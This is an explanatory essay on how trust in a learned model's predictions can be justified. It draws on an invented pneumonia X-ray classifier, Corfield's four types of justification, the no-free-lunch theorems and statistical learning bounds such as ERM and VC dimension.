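# Varieties of Justification in Machine Learning: Why Trust a Learned Model Beyond Its Data

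## What needs justifying when a model meets new cases

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a mathematical function, called a model, to past cases so that a computer can give answers about new ones. Banks use models to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. Fitting shows how well a model handles the past cases but not how it will do on new ones, because any finite set of examples is compatible with many different answers about the cases outside it. The question of justification in machine learning is what, if anything, entitles people to rely on a model's answers about new cases. It descends from the problem of induction, David Hume's eighteenth-century challenge to every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. The question is also practical, because models that are accurate in training often fail in use. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability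 in Machine Learning* (2024), ask whether performance in training can justify relying on a model at all.

### An invented example

Suppose engineers at a hospital want a program that flags pneumonia in chest X-rays. For training data, they collect 10,000 images from their own hospital, which radiologists label "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". They then test the finished program on another 2,000 labelled images from the same hospital that they did not use for training, and it gets 100 wrong. A second hospital, with different scanners and patients, is now considering whether to use the program. This example is invented, but there are real cases like it.

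A learning algorithm takes training data, and often further inputs, and returns a function, the trained model, that gives an output for each new case. The algorithm picks this function from a set of candidates called the hypothesis class, which people usually fix beforehand. If the engineers reduced each X-ray to two numbers, such as the brightness of the lungs and the size of the largest cloudy patch, each image would be a point on a graph, and they could restrict the algorithm to straight lines that separate the "pneumonia" points from the rest. The hypothesis class would then be all such lines, and the trained model would be one of them. Today they would more likely choose a neural network, whose hypothesis class contains every function the network can compute with different values of its internal numerical settings.

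The literature uses the word "model" inconsistently. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that machine learning researchers mostly use it for a single function, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) use it for the whole hypothesis class in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*.

The share of the 10,000 training images that the trained model gets wrong is its training error. That figure can flatter badly. A program that merely stored the 10,000 images with their labels, and answered "no pneumonia" to anything it had not stored, would have a training error of zero and would miss every new patient with the disease. What matters to the hospital is the true risk, the probability that the trained model errs on a new case drawn from the source being studied. If h is the trained model, X a randomly drawn image and Y its correct label, the true risk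 is

L(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y].

Nobody can observe this number directly, but we can estimate it from the 2,000 held-out images as 100/2,000, or 5%, with some sampling error. These images can provide an estimate because they weren't used to choose h. Grote and colleagues explain that people who use the same data both to pick a function and to estimate its accuracy tend to overestimate that accuracy.

The estimate also assumes that old and new cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they come independently from one unchanging source. Independence would fail if the engineers split one patient's scans between the training data and the held-out set, since the program might then score well by recognising patients. The source would change if the hospital replaced its scanners or a new virus altered what pneumonia looks like. Sterkenburg remarks that the i.i.d. assumption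 already works as a kind of postulate that nature is uniform, and reports that specialists disagree about how often it is realistic.

The second hospital is a different source, so the program has a different true risk there, and the 5% does not determine it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how much performance can differ between sources. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored their neural networks by the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on new images from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on images from the NIH. A network trained on both sources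 scored 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The networks did significantly worse on images from hospitals outside their training data in three of the five comparisons. The other two comparisons both involved the Indiana images, which included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a sizeable drop.

Part of the cause was that the hospitals had different rates of pneumonia, which appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. A network could identify which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, using only the image. Ranking the images by hospital, without looking for any sign of disease, gives a score of 0.861 on the combined set. A network can therefore raise its score by learning to recognise the hospital, but this doesn't help it detect pneumonia in Indiana. When Zech and colleagues resampled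 the training data so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on.

More recent classifiers have the same trouble, to varying degrees. In *Benchmarking knowledge distillation for lightweight pneumonia detection* (2026), the strongest network scored 0.955 on an outside collection of children's X-rays from Guangzhou and 0.746 on a second outside collection, from a challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America.

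### Four things one might justify

Someone at the second hospital who asks "can we trust it?" could be asking about a single output, the trained model, the learning algorithm or the decision to deploy. An argument that supports trusting one of these may do little to support trusting the others.

A radiologist looking at one flagged X-ray wants to know whether to believe that this patient has pneumonia. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, treats this as the central question and asks when researchers are justified in believing an algorithm's output. The 5% error rate is a poor guide for a single image because it averages over all of them. If only 100 of the 2,000 held-out images showed pneumonia, a program that never flagged anyone would also have a 5% error rate.

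Some outputs need no account of where they came from, because people can check them directly. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the AI model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day using several independent proof-checking programs, so nobody had to trust the system that produced it. Grote and colleagues similarly argue that scientific hypotheses suggested by a model should be judged by whether they survive further work outside the model. A program's flag on an X-ray is harder to check. A second reading or a further scan takes time and money, and the hospital wants the program partly to save both.

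Justifying a trained model means defending the use of one fixed function on everyone it will be applied to. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes justification, which concerns the model as a whole and its overall track record, from contesting a decision, which concerns only that decision. A hospital can be right to use a model that is wrong about a particular patient, and that patient can object without having to show that the model is bad in general.

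Behind the trained model is the learning algorithm that produced it. Given a different 10,000 images, the same algorithm would have returned a different model, so defending the algorithm means defending a way of going from data to functions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald work at this level. They stress that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class, and conclude that one can reasonably ask such an algorithm only to do as well as possible with the class it receives. A good algorithm may still return a poor function if the sample is unrepresentative. As Grote and colleagues point out, the mathematical guarantees hold before anyone draws the sample. A poor algorithm can also return a good function by luck, and a held-out test may then justify trust in the trained model without justifying the algorithm.

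Error rates alone cannot settle whether to deploy the program. True risk counts a missed pneumonia and a false alarm as one error each, though the harm to a patient is very different. A doctor has also examined the patient and may already have formed a view, so the hospital needs to know whether doctors decide better with the program than without it. Grote and colleagues say that finding this out would ideally take a randomised trial. The same trained model, with the same 5% error rate, might be useful in a ward with no radiologist at night but a nuisance in a ward that has one.

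*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Vallor, Wu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes epistemic justification, which concerns grounds for belief, from moral justification. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* includes fairness, legitimacy and the well-being of the people affected under moral justification. A reliable program could still fail on those counts, for instance if its few errors mostly affected one group of patients.

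### Internalist and externalist justification

Philosophers also disagree about what justification requires of the person who has it. Internalists hold that whether a belief is justified depends only on what lies within the thinker's own perspective, which many of them take to mean reasons the thinker could find by reflection. Externalists hold that it can also depend on facts the thinker couldn't discover by reflection, such as whether the process that produced the belief tends to produce true ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes a test case that Laurence BonJour devised in 1980. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power, or that such a power is possible. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought Norman's belief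 was clearly unjustified, and took this to count against externalism. Some externalists reply that the belief is justified, and others that externalism requires more than reliability.

A radiologist who receives flags from a reliable program but knows nothing about it is roughly in Norman's position. Real radiologists seldom are, because someone can show them the test results. Once they have seen the 100 errors in 2,000, they have a reason they can cite, so Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, finds it plausible that an internalist can also count belief in an accurate model's output as justified, provided no other evidence conflicts with it. The dispute therefore matters most where users cannot see the evidence of reliability, or where none exists. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends the internalist standard on broader grounds, arguing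 that knowledge people can reflect on explains how human knowledge accumulates, while reliability alone cannot.

Durán uses "internal" and "external" differently. For Durán, an account is internal if it justifies an output by tracing how the algorithm produced it, and external if it appeals to things like validation, expert competence and scientific practice. A test report that the radiologist has read is therefore external in Durán's sense, even though it is the kind of reason an internalist about belief requires.

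### Corfield's four types

The best-known attempt to classify the justifications is *Varieties of Justification in Machine Learning* (2010), in which the philosopher David Corfield sorts them into four types. Corfield wanted to introduce philosophers to the guarantees that come with learning techniques, and to start a discussion of whether one framework could cover them all or each needed separate treatment.

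The first is an unbiased estimate of error. A held-out test is the simplest example. If it were repeated many times with fresh test images, the estimates would average out to the true risk. This assumes that the test images come from the same source as the images the program will be used on, and that nobody used them to choose the program. The estimate is unbiased no matter how the program was produced or how large the hypothesis class is.

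The second type, a probabilistic bound on error, is a statement that the true risk is below a given figure with high probability. A test can provide such a bound for a single fixed function. More ambitious bounds use only the training data and cover whichever function the algorithm picks. The i.i.d. assumption alone is not enough for these bounds. The standard versions also require a limit on the hypothesis class's capacity, which is roughly how many different labelings of the data its members can fit.

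Both of these are absolute because they give a figure for the error without reference to any competitor. If the second hospital's patients came from the same source as the first's, its managers could compare that figure with the error they are willing to accept.

Corfield's third type, performance relative to rivals, offers them less. It shows that a method does as well as the alternatives, or nearly so, but not whether the alternatives are any good. Suppose the best straight line through the engineers' square of points misreads 30% of X-rays. An algorithm that returns a line with a true risk of 31% has nearly matched the best line, but that line is still too inaccurate for any hospital to use. The assumptions behind a relative guarantee depend on the version. Comparisons with the best member of a hypothesis class usually keep the i.i.d. assumption, while some guarantees for methods that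 predict one case after another drop it and assume only a fixed list of rivals.

The fourth type of justification, used in the Bayesian approach, is consistency with one's own beliefs. A learner assigns probabilities to the hypotheses before seeing the data, then revises them by the rules of probability. The resulting predictions are justified relative to those starting probabilities. Two teams could start with different probabilities, study the same 10,000 images and disagree about the next patient without either making a mistake by this standard. The approach assumes that the learner can state such probabilities and really holds them. They need not match the world, so the approach alone does not guarantee anything about how often the program will be wrong.

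The four types of justification also apply to different things. A held-out estimate supports a trained model, whatever algorithm produced it, while a guarantee of performance relative to rivals typically supports the algorithm. Bayesian consistency is primarily a property of somebody's beliefs. None of the four is enough to decide whether to deploy a model, because that decision also depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

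Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Accounts of algorithms built on this view came after Corfield's paper. Grote and colleagues trace its application to computing, under the name "computational reliabilism", to work by Durán and Nico Formanek in 2018 on trusting computer simulations, and from there to medical machine learning in 2021. Durán has since extended it to algorithms across the sciences. Computational reliabilism admits a much wider range of evidence than any of the four types. Alongside test results, it counts expert judgement and a history of successful use, neither of which comes with an error bound.

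## Scepticism from the no-free-lunch theorems

A sceptic can challenge all of these justifications by arguing that nobody has any reason to trust one learning algorithm more than another, or more than a coin toss. The argument goes back to Hume, and in the 1990s the no-free-lunch theorems gave it a mathematical form. Some philosophers read the theorems as a more radical version of Hume's scepticism.

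### Hume's argument

According to Hume, every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that nature is uniform. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe his case against this assumption as a fork with a deductive horn and an empirical one. On the deductive horn, pure reasoning cannot prove that nature is uniform, because we can suppose without contradiction that tomorrow will break every pattern seen so far. On the empirical horn, experience cannot support the assumption either, because anyone who concludes from nature's past uniformity that it will stay uniform already assumes that the future resembles the past. If there is no third way to support the assumption, induction has no justification.

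Nelson Goodman made the problem harder in the 1950s by pointing out that past cases always fit several patterns, so even someone who knew that nature was uniform would have to decide which pattern would continue. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. But the rule "divide x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) by 19 and return the remainder" fits the three observations equally well, and it returns 9 for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0.

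### Three days of oatmeal

The no-free-lunch theorems extend this kind of counting to learning algorithms. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's simplest version, someone eats a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only the record of earlier mornings. Over three days there are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A learning algorithm here is a rule that gives a prediction for every possible record. There is one record on the first morning (the empty one), two possible records on the second and four on the third, so each algorithm consists of seven predictions. Each prediction is T or N, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible algorithms.

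Two of the 128, "repeat" and "reverse", predict T on the first morning. After that, "repeat" predicts whatever happened the day before and "reverse" predicts the opposite.

| History | Mistakes by "repeat" | Mistakes by "reverse" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

"Repeat" and "reverse" have the same spread of errors across the eight histories, although only "repeat" looks like learning. Each makes no mistakes in one history, errs a third of the time in three, errs two thirds of the time in another three, and is always wrong in one. The same is true of the other 126 algorithms. For any given algorithm, we could work out the history from the pattern of right and wrong predictions, so the eight histories match the eight possible patterns one to one. If all eight histories count equally,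 every algorithm has an average error of one half.

### The theorem for classification

*A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) and *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proved results of this kind for classification, the task of the pneumonia program. Suppose a bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, and these three features determine whether it is tasty. There are eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them tasty or not. A learner who has tasted six kinds has two left to predict, and four labelings remain possible. Whatever the learner predicts, both predictions are right under one of these labelings, exactly one is right under two of them, and neither is right under the last.

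The general theorem allows any finite number of possible cases, and it allows the link between features and labels to be partly random. Let S be a sample of n training cases, A(S) the model that algorithm A returns, and L_off(A(S)) the probability that this model errs on a case outside S. If we average over samples and over all possible learning situations, with equal weight on each situation, then

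E[L_off(A(S))] = 1/2

for every algorithm A and every n smaller than the number of possible cases. L_off differs from the true risk because it leaves out cases that were in the training data, where a good memory is enough. The result holds when every error counts as one, as it does here, but may fail for other ways of scoring errors.

The number of digital X-rays of a given size is finite, so the theorem covers them. On this average, the program that stored its 10,000 images and answered "no pneumonia" to everything else has the same error on new images as the best neural network.

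Wolpert concluded that there are no a priori distinctions between learning algorithms. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms, the first beats the second in "as many" situations as the second beats the first. He did not claim that algorithms perform equally well in practice, and said he was concerned with what one can formally establish without assumptions about the situation.

Wolpert's most striking example involves cross-validation, a standard way to choose between candidate algorithms. The user splits the training data into parts, trains each candidate on all the parts but one, and scores it on the part left out. After repeating this for every part, the user picks the candidate with the fewest errors. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines a scientist A who works this way and a scientist B who, given the same candidates, picks the one with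 the most errors. Both scientists follow a fixed procedure for turning data into a trained model, so both procedures are learning algorithms and the theorem applies to them. Wolpert concludes that we have "no a priori basis for preferring" A's results to B's.

This is easy to check with two candidate rules from *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021). One gives every unseen case the most common training label, and the other gives it the least common. Suppose all six bowls tasted so far were bad. Scientist A finds that the majority rule makes no errors in cross-validation, adopts it, and predicts that the last two kinds of bowl are bad. Scientist B adopts the opposite rule and predicts that both are tasty. A wins if both are bad, B wins if both are tasty, and they tie in the two cases where only one is tasty. The six tastings don't rule out any of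 these four cases.

The theorems correspond to Hume's deductive horn, because they concern what mathematics alone can establish. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, scepticism also needs the empirical horn. The hospital's engineers might argue that their situation is a favourable one, citing the 5% error rate on their 2,000 held-out images. The sceptic replies that those images are only more past cases. If every labelling counts equally, the labels of unseen images are independent of the labels of those already seen, so the test result is no guide to the next patient.

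### Whether every situation should count equally

Critics first objected to the equal weights. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accept that Schaffer's result is true but argue that his way of adding up performance is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Giving every labeling the same weight amounts to choosing each unseen label by flipping a fair coin. Data can't help predict a fair coin, so learning is impossible in such a universe, and that is the only reason all algorithms do equally well there.

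Equal weights amount to a very strong opinion, though they may look like the modest choice for someone who knows nothing. After a thousand tasty breakfasts in a row, a person who held this opinion would still put the chance of another at one half. Rudolf Carnap described the corresponding rule in 1950 as a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future". Gerhard Schurz adds that people who weight all sequences equally are certain in advance that the world is irregular.

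The hospital's test shows how strong the opinion is. If a fair coin had decided the label of every held-out image, a program would have had less than a 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰ chance of getting 100 or fewer of the 2,000 wrong. Someone who had given even a small probability to a more regular world would, after seeing that result, stop believing that a coin had decided the labels. The sceptic can still point to worlds that are regular in every case tested so far and random from then on, but this is Hume's argument, and the theorems add nothing to it.

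Many critics go further and assert that the real world is regular, as Rao and colleagues conjectured. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, support this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data. Almost all datasets drawn uniformly at random have high complexity, whereas real problems tend to produce data of low complexity. They argue that neural networks are also biased towards low complexity.

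That may well explain why neural networks succeed, and Wolpert could agree. He wrote in 1996 that some algorithms do better in the real world because situations there are not uniformly distributed. But knowing only that the distribution is uneven doesn't help us choose an algorithm, because it could favour B as easily as A. To choose A, we have to know which situations are more common, and the evidence for that comes from datasets already seen. Goldblum and colleagues' observation is therefore a reply to someone who believes the world is random, but it doesn't resolve the empirical horn of Hume's dilemma.

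### Who has to justify what

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think these critics accepted a burden of proof they did not have. Wolpert uses "prior" to mean the actual probability distribution over learning situations, whereas a Bayesian's prior records a learner's beliefs. He wrote that "the burden is on the user of a particular learning algorithm" to show that the true prior suits the algorithm. But the claim that all algorithms are equivalent also depends on a prior, the uniform one, which Wolpert has not justified. A critic can therefore doubt that claim without justifying a non-uniform prior or proving that some algorithms are better.

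Wolpert had earlier proved a more cautious claim in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, namely that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify a correlation between how well a function fits the training data and how well it does on other data. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, this leaves it possible that no algorithm is better than any other. In the 1996 paper, Wolpert concluded from this that there are no a priori distinctions between algorithms, which does not follow.

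Wolpert's defence of the stronger claim is that the uniform prior is not a freak case. Imagine listing every possible prior. For any two algorithms, he argues, there are as many priors that favour the first as favour the second, so the uniform prior is the average case. The mathematics behind this is short. Let f be a possible situation, N the number of them, π a prior, and E[loss | f] an algorithm's expected error on unseen cases in situation f. Under the prior π the expected error is the sum over all f of π(f) × E[loss | f]. If we now average over all priors with equal weight, symmetry ensures that each situation has an average probability of 1/N, so

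average over π of E_π[loss] = (1/N) × (sum over f of E[loss | f]).

The right-hand side is the expected error under the uniform prior, which is the same for every algorithm. The defence is weak because, as the derivation shows, giving equal weight to all priors is equivalent to adopting the uniform prior, so the second average provides no independent support for the first. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the defence inconclusive because a critic who saw no reason to weight all situations equally will see no reason to weight all priors equally either.

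In 2021, replying to Schurz, Wolpert denied that the theorems assume anything about which prior is correct. He called them a mathematical tool for comparing algorithms and said it was a "category error" to read an epistemic assumption into them. This defends the theorems against Rao and colleagues' objection, but if the equal weights are only a device for calculation, then "as many situations" describes a sum and is no reason to be indifferent between cross-validation and its opposite. Any proof that cross-validation is superior on unseen cases still needs an assumption about the world. Wolpert also accepts that the theorems compare each algorithm's average separately, so algorithms can still differ head to head. Schurz's own answer to the theorems uses such differences.

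Sterkenburg and Grünwald object more basically that it is unclear what a probability distribution over learning situations would be. If it expresses somebody's degrees of belief, that person has to defend them, and philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the idea that ignorance requires a uniform prior. Wolpert seems to have physical chances in mind, which someone who knew enough about physics and the universe's boundary conditions could in principle calculate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see little reason to think that such chances exist, or that they would be uniform if they did.

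### What survives without the average

A weaker claim, which requires no prior, is that every algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. This claim does not cover the many standard algorithms that also take a hypothesis class as an input.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove a version of this claim in their textbook, using true risk, which includes errors on cases already seen. If the training sample contains no more than half of the possible cases, then for every algorithm there is a situation in which its expected true risk is at least a quarter, while another algorithm's is zero. The better algorithm in such proofs may ignore the data and always return the same function, which happens to be the right one.

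Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, finds less artificial rival methods for predicting an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. For each method there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in other situations too. Some methods are therefore strictly better than others, contrary to the idea that all algorithms are equivalent, but none is best. Each method also has what Belot calls an evil twin, which succeeds only where the original fails. Every method fails far more widely than it succeeds. In the simplest case, the sequences it can learn could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, while those it cannot learn are too numerous for any such list. This comparison involves no probabilities, so it does not imply that a method will probably fail on the sequence it is given.

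The weaker claim is enough to show that every algorithm of this kind has an inductive bias, a preference for some ways of extending the data over others. An algorithm that draws straight lines through the engineers' graph of brightness against patch size will do well if a straight line roughly separates the sick patients from the healthy ones. If pneumonia appears at both very low and very high brightness, the algorithm will do badly on X-rays that a more flexible one could classify. Anyone who chooses between the two relies on an assumption about what pneumonia looks like, and the theorems don't settle whether that assumption is a good one.

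### Choosing a bias by its record

The no-free-lunch theorem also applies to choosing an algorithm by its past success. The engineers might use a neural network on chest X-rays because neural networks have done well on retinal scans and skin photographs. Wolpert's 2020 paper examines this reasoning through two fictional professors, Smith and Jones, who each devise algorithms for a series of problems. Smith's have usually done better. One rule predicts that Smith's will keep doing better, and another predicts that Jones's will suddenly start to. Each past problem is a training case labelled with the winner's name, so the theorem applies to the two rules. The second rule does better than the first in as many possible worlds as it does worse, even if Jones supplies the same algorithm every time and it only searches at random.

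Ebtekar and colleagues give a general proof. Suppose a learner faces a series of problems, each of which is to find a function that assigns one of k labels to each of n cases. There are kⁿ such functions, so we can number them. The series then becomes a single function from each problem's position to the number of its solution. Learning what kinds of problem to expect means predicting new values of this function from old ones. This is an ordinary learning problem, so the usual counting argument applies. For example, there are 256 ways to assign one of two labels to each of eight kinds of oatmeal. Even if a learner has seen the complete solutions to nine such problems and they were all the same, the tenth solution could still be any of the 256.

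Sterkenburg and Grünwald's objection to equal weights applies here too, since counting possible continuations does not make them equally probable. But Ebtekar and colleagues' main conclusion, that past success cannot be the root justification for an inductive bias, doesn't depend on equal probabilities. Someone who relies on past success must also assume that the next problem resembles the earlier ones, which past success alone does not establish. With that assumption, success on retinal scans may be good evidence about X-rays. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues similarly that, in statistics, a formal procedure for choosing assumptions is itself built on assumptions, which need justifying in turn.

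Creatures that learn well evolved from ancestors that presumably knew nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model based on their number example to show that selection alone need not produce this ability. In the model, an infinite population of creatures meets one number a day, and each creature is born with a fixed function that maps the numbers 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range. A creature survives the day only if its function returns the number it was given. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor's function is correct for all three. If the original population contained all possible functions in equal proportions, only 1 in 19 of these survivors will survive a fourth day with a new number, which is no better than chance. Survival improves if simple functions were more common at the start, as they might be if the first creatures grew out of molecules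 that form simple circuits. In that case, however, the bias was present before selection began.

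## Justification relative to a hypothesis class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer the no-free-lunch theorems by pointing out that many standard algorithms need a hypothesis class as well as data. An engineer who wants the best line through a graph of brightness against patch size has to supply both the X-rays and the set of lines. The bias then comes from the engineer, who can choose a different class for the next problem.

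This separates the question of whether the procedure is good from the question of whether straight lines are suitable for detecting pneumonia. We can answer the first question mathematically, by proving that the procedure does nearly as well as the best member of whatever class it is given. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this a model-relative justification, using "model" for the hypothesis class. Bayesian learning has a second input, the prior. Some algorithms don't fit this picture. For example, nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new X-ray the most common label among the training images most similar to it, has no obvious hypothesis class as an input.

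### Choosing among 1,000 rules

The simplest procedure that takes both training data and a hypothesis class as inputs is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which returns the member of the class that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Suppose the engineers write down 1,000 rules for spotting pneumonia before they collect any images. ERM tries all 1,000 on the training images and returns the one with the lowest training error.

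ERM can fail badly when there are too few images. Suppose the engineers have only ten images and all 1,000 rules are worthless, so that each rule has a 50% chance of being right on each image, independently of the other rules and images. Any one rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but there is about a 62% chance that at least one of the 1,000 will. In that case, ERM would return a rule with a training error of zero and a true risk of one half.

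To find out how many images are enough, start with a single rule h, chosen before the images arrive. Let L(h) be its true risk and L_S(h) its training error on a sample S of n images that satisfy the i.i.d. assumption. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, states that for any margin ε

P[ |L_S(h) − L(h)| > ε ] ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

With 2,120 images and a margin of 5 percentage points, the right-hand side is about 1 in 20,000. But ERM might return any of the 1,000 rules, so the engineers need all 1,000 training errors to be accurate at once. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is known as the union bound. The chance that any of the 1,000 training errors is off by more than 5 points is therefore at most 1,000 in 20,000, or 5%. In general, with K rules and a tolerated failure probability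 δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

For K = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05 this comes to 2,119.3, hence 2,120 images.

Now let ĥ be the rule that ERM returns and h* the rule with the lowest true risk. Whenever all the training errors are accurate to within ε,

L(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε ≤ L_S(h*) + ε ≤ L(h*) + 2ε.

The first and last steps rely on the training errors being accurate estimates of true risk. The middle step holds because ERM selects ĥ, the rule with the lowest training error. So with at least 95% probability, the true risk of ĥ is within 10 points of the lowest in the class.

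Ten points is a large margin for a hospital, but it shrinks with more data. With 10,000 images, the training errors are accurate to within 2.3 points and the chosen rule is within 4.6 points of the best. The number of rules matters little, because the number of images needed grows only with its logarithm. Keeping the training errors accurate to within 5 points would take 3,501 images for a million rules and 738 for a single rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove a related result, that ERM's true risk, averaged over samples, exceeds the best rule's by at most √(ln K / 2n), or about 4 points for 1,000 rules and 2,120 images.

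This argument requires the i.i.d. assumption, and the engineers must have settled on the rules before they saw the images. It doesn't assume anything about what pneumonia looks like, or that any of the rules is good.

### Infinite classes

There are infinitely many straight lines, so the union bound is useless for them. But many lines sort a given set of images in the same way, so we can count the different labelings the class can produce instead of the lines themselves. In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published a way to measure this capacity. Their measure, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of cases that the members of a class can label in every possible way.

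If the engineers may call either side of a line on their graph "pneumonia", each candidate is a half-plane. Half-planes can produce all eight labelings of three points that form a triangle. No set of four points allows all sixteen labelings. If the four are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from all of them. Half-planes therefore have VC dimension 3. This equals the number of parameters of a line in the plane, and Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022), in *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, note that the match holds for linear families generally.

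A family with only one parameter can have infinite VC dimension. One example is the family of curves sin(αx), which differ only in the number α. We label a point x "pneumonia" if the curve is positive there. Raising α makes the curve oscillate faster, and however many of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on we take, we can give them any labeling by choosing a suitable α.

A class has the property of uniform convergence if, for every margin and every failure probability, some sample size is large enough to make all its training errors accurate at once, whatever the source of the data. The fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory states that a class has this property if and only if its VC dimension is finite. These are also exactly the classes for which some algorithm can guarantee a nearly best function from a sample whose size does not depend on the source, and ERM is always such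 an algorithm. If d is the VC dimension, the necessary sample size is, up to constant factors,

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

With δ = 0.05 this expression is about 17 times as large for a class of dimension 100 as for half-planes.

For a class of infinite VC dimension, no sample size is enough for every source. The proof uses the no-free-lunch theorem from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook, which states that every algorithm fails in some situation where another succeeds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that if the failing algorithm is ERM with one class, the successful one can be ERM with another. In that case, the theorem counts against the choice of class. Even a finite VC dimension can be so large that the bounds are useless in practice, as usually happens with neural networks that can fit even random labels.

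### What the training error reveals

Uniform convergence supports two guarantees. The first is that ERM returns a nearly best member of the class, which is a case of Corfield's performance relative to rivals. The second is that the training error of the returned function is close to its true risk, which is one of Corfield's probabilistic bounds on error. Sterkenburg calls this second one the "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee.

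Suppose that even the best of the 1,000 rules has a true risk of 30%. Then, with 2,120 images, there is at least a 95% probability that the lowest training error will be between 25% and 35%. The near-best guarantee still holds, but the engineers can see that these rules are too inaccurate and look for others. With a much richer class, they might not get this warning. The program that stored its training images, for example, had a training error of zero, however badly it did on new patients.

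Both guarantees concern what will probably happen, as judged before anyone draws the sample. The 95% describes the procedure, not the particular sample the engineers end up with. Suppose ERM returns a rule with a training error of 3%. It doesn't follow that the rule's true risk is below 8% with 95% probability. If earlier research had shown that no rule of this sort errs less than 20% of the time, the engineers should conclude that they had drawn one of the rare misleading samples.

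Drawing a conclusion about this rule from the guarantee takes a further step, and Sterkenburg mentions two candidates. One, in the style of the statistician Ronald Fisher, is to argue that either the training error is close to the true risk or something exceptional has happened, and that we can reasonably dismiss the second possibility. The other, associated with Jerzy Neyman, is to treat the guarantee as support for a policy, since people who always act on such training errors will go wrong only a small fraction of the time. Sterkenburg doesn't choose between them but accepts that such guarantees justify a method. Assigning a probability to this particular rule requires a prior.

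### Cross-validation against its opposite

In Wolpert's example, scientist A chooses the candidate algorithm that does best in cross-validation, and scientist B chooses the one that does worst. The no-free-lunch theorem gives no reason to prefer A's method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that there is a reason if we compare each scientist's performance with that of the candidates they were given.

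Their proof covers a simplified version in which A trains every candidate algorithm on the first half of the data and keeps the trained model with the fewest errors on the second half. Once trained, the models form a finite class, and choosing among them with the second half is ERM. With m candidates and n labelled cases in total, A's expected true risk is at most that of the best candidate trained on half the data, plus √(ln m / n). By the same argument, B's expected true risk is at least that of the worst candidate, minus the same amount.

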